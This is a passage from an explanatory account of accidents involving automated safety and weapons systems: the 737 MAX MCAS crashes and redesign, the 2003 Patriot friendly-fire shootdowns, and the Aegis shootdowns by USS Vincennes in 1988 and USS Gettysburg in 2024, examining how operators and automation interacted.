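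The false angle from the damaged sensor also affected the autopilot and the automatic throttle. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, and it lowered the nose to reach a false minimum speed that was above the aircraft's maximum of 340 knots. The autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds. The automatic throttle left the engines at take-off thrust. Then the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS became active.

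The times below are approximate and combine the intervals from the NTSB and BEA accounts. One unit of trim is about one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| Before MCAS activates | The aircraft is in manual flight | 4.6 units |
| 0 to 9 seconds | First activation; the captain pulls on the column | 2.1 units |
| 12 seconds | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | Still about 2.1 units |
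| 19 seconds | Second activation begins | Moving nose-down |
| About half a minute | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds, and the crew cut off the trim motor | 2.3 units |
| 32 seconds before impact | Two brief nose-up inputs, which suggest that the trim motor is on again | Slight nose-up movement |
| About 27 seconds before impact | MCAS activates again and the aircraft pitches down | Moving nose-down |

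On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the captain made his first trim input about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, although he was already pulling on the control column with a force of 100 to 125 pounds. On Lion Air 610, the crew's first input also came after the ten-second stabiliser movement had ended. Both responses were much slower than Boeing had assumed.

The Ethiopian crew cut off the motor, following the directive. But the stabiliser was still more than two units below its earlier position, so the captain had to keep pulling on the column with about 80 pounds of force. With the motor off, the crew could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. Meanwhile, the speed rose to between 360 and 375 knots, and the BEA concluded that the forces on both the column and the wheel became unmanageable.

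After the accidents, the FAA had Boeing test the force needed to turn the trim wheel. The results met the requirements up to the maximum operating speed, but Flight 302 was flying faster than that. Cutting off the motor was therefore enough only if the crew first trimmed the aircraft or kept its speed down.

### Tests that left out the other alarms

To test an unwanted activation, Boeing's engineers made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that the purpose was to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. So the engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, and the pilots did not face the stick shaker or the speed and altitude alerts that would have come with it.

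The fault was easier to recognise in the simulator, where the movement of the stabiliser was the only problem. On the three real flights, alarms had been going off since take-off, before MCAS acted, and several checklists seemed to apply. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. The three crews responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

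Even the Lion Air crew that landed safely needed several activations to identify the problem, and then briefly switched the trim motor back on. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would respond wrongly. But if they did so only once in ten thousand times, the figure worked out earlier for a major fault, two crashes in three flights would have been extremely unlikely.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

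Investigators disagreed over how much the Ethiopian pilots contributed to their accident. In its final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause and listed only contributing factors that concerned MCAS. The US and French agencies accepted Boeing's role but argued that the report left out the crew's mistakes. Ethiopia did not include the American comments in the report, so the NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing them itself.

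The BEA objected mainly to how the report treated the minutes before MCAS acted. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have disengaged the automatic throttle and followed the stall procedure from memory. The airspeed alert called for another checklist, with a set pitch and thrust. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot and left the engines at take-off thrust. He first tried at about 350 feet, below the airline's 500-foot minimum. After a second attempt failed six seconds later, he asked, "What's going on?" The first officer, who had about 300 flying hours, did not answer, and the BEA thought he was overwhelmed.

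The BEA also thought the captain should have used more electric trim after MCAS activated. Crews in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to trim until the control column felt light again. However, those pilots were helping to investigate an MCAS accident and presumably knew what to expect, which weakens the evidence from the sessions.

Investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators thought "production quality defects" were the likely cause, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The US and French agencies concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. The BEA relied on wind tunnel tests, modelling and failure analysis by the sensor's manufacturer. The manufacturer had an interest in the outcome, but both agencies accepted the evidence. The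 cause matters little for the design of MCAS, since Boeing had to expect both defects and bird strikes.

What the crew knew about MCAS is less clear. The Ethiopian report criticised the lack of documentation for pilots, and the NTSB called that finding misleading because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. But the BEA noted that the airline relied solely on an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had read and understood the documents. The crew discussed and used the cut-off switches, so they knew at least part of the procedure.

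Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played an even greater role than design and certification. The evidence that the pilots made mistakes is strong, and lower thrust might have kept the hand wheel usable, but it is harder to show that those mistakes mattered more than the design. The crew still had control before MCAS first acted, and the earlier Lion Air crew had completed a flight with the stick shaker running throughout.

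Boeing had classed the hazard as "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. If trained pilots can become confused, miss alerts and forget to reduce thrust, that assumption was unsafe, and the crew's mistakes do not justify it. The BEA itself wanted the accident report to examine why the crew acted as they did, including their training, their experience and how the airline was organised.

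### The redesign

The FAA approved the revised MAX on 18 November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS in three ways:

- **Two sensors compared.** MCAS cannot act if the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 5.5°. The difference was about 20° on both Lion Air flights and 59° on Ethiopian 302, so this check would have blocked MCAS on all three.
- **One activation per event.** MCAS can act again only after the measured angle has returned to a low value. The pilots' trim switches no longer reset it.
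- **Limited authority.** MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the elevators still have enough travel for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone.

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. This is enough for MCAS, which can stay off when they disagree, whereas the A330 on Flight 72 needed an angle-of-attack value to keep its stall protection working. If both MAX sensors give a similar false reading, the comparison will not catch it, but the other two changes limit the harm.

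Boeing had used similar safeguards before. An earlier version of MCAS, on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, took readings from at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the stick, according to the House committee.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. While checking this, Boeing and the FAA found that another fault in the aircraft, this time in the flight control computers, still required a timely response from the pilots. They considered this fault extremely unlikely, but Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers' trim commands and shuts down erroneous commands.

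Boeing made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every MAX and revised or added eight procedures for pilots. The FAA required MAX pilots at US airlines to complete special training that covered MCAS. Boeing and the FAA evaluated the new design and procedures in a simulator with airline crews from the US and abroad, chosen to represent the range of pilots likely to fly the aircraft.

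## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. Like Boeing with MCAS, the Army relied on operators to catch an assessment algorithm's mistakes. Patriot crews saw their target only as a symbol on a screen and had no physical cue like the aircraft movement a pilot can feel.

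### How Patriot classifies a track

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and motion, and assigns it a type such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so a crew that sees an object classified as one would conclude that it is probably the target.

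The computer classifies an object by comparing its flight with stored criteria. The battery also sends an IFF query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot uses the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics that identify a hostile missile. The design therefore assumes that friendly aircraft have working transponders.

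Patriot can then fire in semi-automatic mode (in-the-loop control), where the operator must authorise the engagement, or in automatic mode (supervisory control), where it fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

### Firing logic from a nuclear defence system

Hawley, the Army psychologist who called such algorithms "brittle", began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against long-range nuclear missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley's recollection is the only public evidence for the link, but he was in a good position to know.

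Once someone had authorized Safeguard to engage, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thought this reasonable for a system meant to stop a nuclear attack "at the edge of space". There would have been few friendly aircraft at that altitude to hit by mistake, and letting a warhead through would have been far worse than wasting an interceptor. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are more ambiguous. Its automatic mode was still all-or-nothing like Safeguard's, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement once it had begun.

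When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. It later upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to work through each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles.

A different flaw in that war caused a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to track a Scud on 25 February 1991. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. A government audit, which The Register's *Patriot missile* reprints in part, traced the failure to a loss of precision each time the computer converted its clock reading. The error grew the longer the system ran, and after more than 100 hours the system was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Nobody had expected a battery to run for so long without a restart. The corrected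 software arrived the day after the attack.

The Army nevertheless came home convinced that Patriot worked. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode, but the Army still reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automated air defence, but it had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

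### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time, it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

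The British board of inquiry found that the programmed criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began to descend. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This part of the error was a functional insufficiency that required no component failure, and its triggering condition was an ordinary landing approach.

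Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, told The Register that speed alone should have distinguished the Tornado from an anti-radiation missile. He said the only such missile in the area was the American HARM, which flies at about 2,000 feet per second, twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado must have been flying at little more than 800. The board's finding only partly explains why Patriot confused them. Criteria meant to fit every anti-radiation missile in the world would presumably have to accept slower ones, but the actual thresholds are not public.

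A working transponder would have prevented the engagement whatever the criteria. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. Both failed, for separate reasons:

- Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. But the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the whole mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit.
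- The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could not use that mode. The board thought its poor communications might have made the codes harder to obtain.

The airspace plan included a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed. Postol doubted that the transponder had even failed. He read the British summary as implying that the battery's data recorder was off, in which case nobody could confirm that the battery's crew had queried the aircraft properly. The summary does not mention the recorder, but it states that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout.

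The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the US, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a crew with more information about the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew who knew that the silent aircraft was one of a pair would have had a strong reason to doubt the symbol.

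The British board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures. The planners who wrote those procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. An early account, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), put some of the blame on the aircrew, reporting that the Tornado had failed to return through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

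### A minute to decide

According to the board, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and neglected the specific threat from Iraq and how to detect false alarms. Waiting would also have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept approaching them.

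Other sources give different times. The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available for the decision at less than ten seconds. These figures may measure different intervals, but nobody has reconciled them in public. The crew could perhaps have called the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the symbol.

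It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes a crew who decided to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

No investigation blamed the Patriot crew. Britain's defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" and within the rules. Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking IFF by query and reply after every take-off, and adding a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

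### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

Pilots were now afraid of Patriot. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi one and fired at the battery, but nobody was hurt. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, named Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last email home. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq each day.

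Hawley reports that commanders had meanwhile ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. They wanted a second look at each target before an engagement.

On 2 April, White was flying back to the carrier with another F/A-18 when a track for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced the track and there was no missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

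When a Patriot system is in semi-automatic mode, someone still has to authorise the shot after a launcher is readied. Because this system was in automatic mode, standby was the only safeguard against firing, and the order to ready a launcher removed it. The commanders had given a person control over the final step before launch without making sure that the person would recognise it as such.

The missile fired at the false track was a PAC-3, a newer type of interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it. Near the end of its flight, it switched on its own radar seeker to search for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The seeker found White's aircraft instead, and the missile hit the plane.

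*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, described operators struggling to tell real targets from false ones. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into the command post shouting at them not to shoot. So people could sometimes catch a false track, at least when an expert was nearby.

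The official account of White's death differs from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary that Central Command released twenty months after the shootdown. According to the summary, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also mistook it for a missile. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

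Two radars that independently detect the same missile are good evidence that it exists. But if interference between the radars caused the false track, this agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, closer to a report from one radar, because the two created the track together and classified it with the same software. The summary did not explain why the operators had been fooled, so it neither confirms nor rules out interference.

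CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, gave a third version in 2019, in which the system recommended firing and the operator approved without independent scrutiny. This implies that the system was in semi-automatic mode, and it contradicts Hawley's account of an unintended launch. Central Command's version fits his better, because an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley's explanation is the most detailed, and he studied the incidents for the Army with access to its investigations. But he published it fourteen years after the incidents, and in his own 2007 report he wrote only that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

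The sources also disagree about blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a criticism he considered hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no details. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

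### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered the two shootdowns in light of the number of aircraft in the sky. In thirty days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile engaged, which the Board rounded to 4,000 to one.

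Measured per flight, mistakes were very rare:

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about one sortie in 20,000

Measured per engagement, they were common. Hawley counts eleven engagements by US units, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft:

2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

Both figures describe the same two errors. Suppose that friendly aircraft make *F* flights, each with a probability *e* of a mistaken engagement, and that the system engages *M* real missiles. The expected number of mistaken engagements is *F* × *e*, and their share of all engagements is roughly:

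*F* × *e* ÷ (*F* × *e* + *M*)

When *F* is thousands of times larger than *M*, even a tiny *e* makes mistakes a large share of engagements. To limit mistakes to one engagement in a hundred in the Iraq war, *e* would have had to be about one in 450,000, some 22 times lower than it was. If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles, the same two errors would have made up only 0.2% of engagements. The automatic design suited a heavy missile attack like that, in which an operator would have had far better reason to trust the symbol.

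The same reasoning applies to a missing IFF reply. If 1% of sorties had flown with a silent transponder (an invented figure, for illustration), there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, compared with the nine missiles. Since all nine were ballistic missiles, the Tornado was the only target that US Patriot crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile in the whole war.

These error rates are rough. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval for *e* runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Board pointed out that the 60 deployed batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was lower still. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, that error began with a track that belonged to no aircraft, and the chance of such an error would depend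 more on the number of radars than on the number of flights. Ding gives the share of friendly-fire incidents as three in twelve, but this includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, and the ninth was probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews did not fire at another six because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Board conceded that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, though their short range made them harder to intercept.

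The Board also identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Second, air defence systems did not share or match tracks as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating methods, displays and software did not suit the war. The Army had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks and trained operators to trust it, then used it in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

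The Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4, share information better and set up safe return corridors for aircraft. For Patriot itself, it called for "more operator involvement and control", with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible. Hawley also quotes an extract recommending that crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

The Board's full report and the Army's inquiry reports are classified, and Britain published only a non-technical summary of its own report. The Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

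### Crews who did as they were trained

The general in charge of Army air defence at first suspected that the operators had not been vigilant enough. He asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could assign tracks to the wrong type. The developers did not fully correct this problem, and operator training did not cover it. The developers assumed that crews would make up for the errors, but nobody tested whether crews could. Training consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills", and the board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Army's human-factors reviews of Patriot also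 omitted earlier accidents with similar automation, such as the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Ding goes further and doubts that even experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. He blames a development process in which operators tried the system only when it was too late to change the design. The Tornado shootdown partly supports him, since skill could not have supplied the missing codes or communications. But the British board thought a better-informed crew would probably have held fire, and a tactical director who knew the batteries' mode would not have ordered the launchers to ready.

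Hawley agreed with the call for more operator control but doubted it would achieve much. He argued that people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of firing decisions. Yet in tests of new software meant to correct the problems of 2003, Hawley's team still saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft far too often.

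After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would have been impractical against ballistic missiles, but no more arrived. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a later Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The restriction therefore protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft, which it failed to do with the Tornado.

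## Two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis warships, 1988 and 2024

Patriot crews mostly accepted the type that the computer assigned to each track. On two US Navy cruisers with the Aegis combat system, people identified the tracks themselves and got them wrong. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both captains chose to fire, but their decisions depended on what information Aegis had or had not supplied to their crews.

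### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems (Bode and Watts, 2021), quotes the Navy's description of it as a "total weapon system, from detection to kill". Its SPY-1 radar can reportedly follow more than a hundred targets at once. The computer numbers each track and shares it with other ships over a data link. The crew watch the tracks from the combat information centre, a job that the American Homefront Project (2025) compares to air traffic control.

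In 1988, Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Operators on the Vincennes could not tell from the radar whether a contact was large or small. They had to infer its type from its course, speed, altitude and IFF replies, any radar signals it emitted, and its response to radio warnings.

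The main advantage the system gave the crew was time, because its radar had such a long range. Crowe conceded that a ship close to an airfield loses much of this advantage. The Vincennes detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off, and its missile hit the airliner about seven minutes later.

### How an airliner became an F-14

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat information centre. The crew had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport with both military and civilian traffic. They also knew that in May 1987 the captain of USS Stark had held fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and that two missiles from the jet had killed 37 of his sailors.

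Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ship. It answered IFF queries with a Mode III code, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the ship's identification supervisor also saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use and which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, traced this reply to how the IFF equipment worked. An operator selected a track on the console and set a "range gate", the distance from which the equipment would accept replies. The gate did not move with the aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away.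 Atmospheric conditions that morning could carry radio signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner's track. The false match appeared only on the separate IFF indicator, and the crew believed it. The equipment worked as specified, but its designers had assumed that a busy operator would keep moving the gate by hand.

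### A climb reported as a descent

The ship's data tapes recorded the airliner climbing all the way from take-off until the missile hit. Several crew members remembered something else.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis computer | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Descending |
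| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles (missile impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Other members of the same crew had the correct altitudes. The operators who broadcast radio warnings to the aircraft read out 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. The captain, Will Rogers, also received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, whose job included updating the commanders over the voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

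Fogarty could not fully explain the error. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he already believes. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, and an attacker would be expected to dive. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have mixed up altitude and range, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. An aircraft's range shrinks as it approaches, so either mistake would sound like a descent.

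A later explanation is that Rogers used an outdated track number for the airliner. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had it as 4131. The computer matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131, and then gave 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* says that Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

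The tapes partly support this. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the launch, yet two men later remembered a speed of 445 or 450. However, both recalled that speed together with an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner had climbed through that height when it was more than 25 miles from the ship, and passed it again only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Their memories may therefore date from after the shootdown. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers called up on their consoles, and Fogarty's report does not mention the renumbering as a cause.

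If the track-number account is right, the computer correctly merged two records of one aircraft. The danger came from reusing the old number within minutes, while people were still saying it aloud.

### What the screens left out

Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens. These showed each track's position, course and speed, and a label that an operator could type in, but could not show altitude. An operator typed "F-14" onto the airliner's track, so the screens prominently displayed the false identification but not the altitude, which was evidence against it.

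Each console showed an aircraft's altitude as a number on a small read-out. The read-out did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive figures. Rogers did not normally use his read-out, because he thought his operators were better at reading them. His air warfare officer had a read-out in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it.

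The large screens also showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles wide. Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, but it was well inside the airway.

He also gave weight to the aircraft's failure to answer the repeated warnings that the Vincennes had broadcast on military and civilian emergency frequencies. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners. A crew with that experience would naturally expect the next aircraft to be military. But Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

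One officer did stand up and tell Rogers that the contact was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, which did not have Aegis, the captain saw the aircraft climbing, detected no fighter radar and concluded that it was an airliner. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the Sides was 18 miles from the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that he did not pass his conclusion to the Vincennes because he assumed its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than he had.

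### How much the false descent mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about this. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and it could also have attacked from 13,000 feet. He didn't think the F-14 label was decisive either, because without it the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile".

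Crowe's argument shows that correct altitudes might not have saved the airliner. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to shoot, because his crew detected no fighter radar. He was evidently open to contrary evidence, and a report that the plane was climbing steadily would have given him more. Fogarty himself wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

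The false information persisted after the engagement. The ship reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet, and Crowe first told the public that it had been diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

When Fogarty's findings leaked, the press reported that they cleared Aegis of blame, and Time titled its article *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Fogarty did write that the system had "functioned as designed". He recommended no discipline for the crew, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air warfare officer. Bode and Watts argue that "human error" is too simple a verdict because it draws attention away from how people and machines work together. Fogarty's own recommendations support this view, since he wanted the Navy to consider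 showing altitude on the large screens and to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Thirty-six years later, the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the night of 21 December 2024, the group carried out its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A few hours after the strikes, the Gettysburg's crew mistook American jets returning to the carrier for more cruise missiles.

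A warship has several ways to recognise a friendly jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times describe the Navy's 152-page investigation, which found problems with nearly all of them:

- The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Operators reported out-of-date returns, missing replies in an encrypted mode, and replies that the system did not match to the radar picture it shared with other ships.
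- Jets send their positions over Link 16, a military data network. The ship had lost the link repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and it was down for about three hours that evening.
- The ship's own radar can follow a jet home. But the crew had reduced the radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before they fired.
- An E-2D radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar too.

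The crew could also have recognised the jets from the flight plan, but the Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not know when the aircraft would leave or return. Some believed all the jets had already landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

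### Silence from a system that cannot hear

The watch in the combat information centre had just changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Earlier failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command.

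This matters because the absence of a reply is evidence only if the ship could have received one. Suppose that a friendly aircraft fails to answer a working IFF system with probability *s*, and that the ship's own IFF works with probability *w*. A friendly aircraft then appears silent with probability:

1 − *w* × (1 − *s*)

An enemy missile never replies to IFF. If *s*, the chance that a friendly jet doesn't reply to a working IFF system, is 2% (an invented figure) and the ship's IFF certainly works, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the ship's IFF works only half the time, silence is about twice as likely from a missile. If the IFF is down, silence is equally likely from both, so the crew can't use it to tell them apart.

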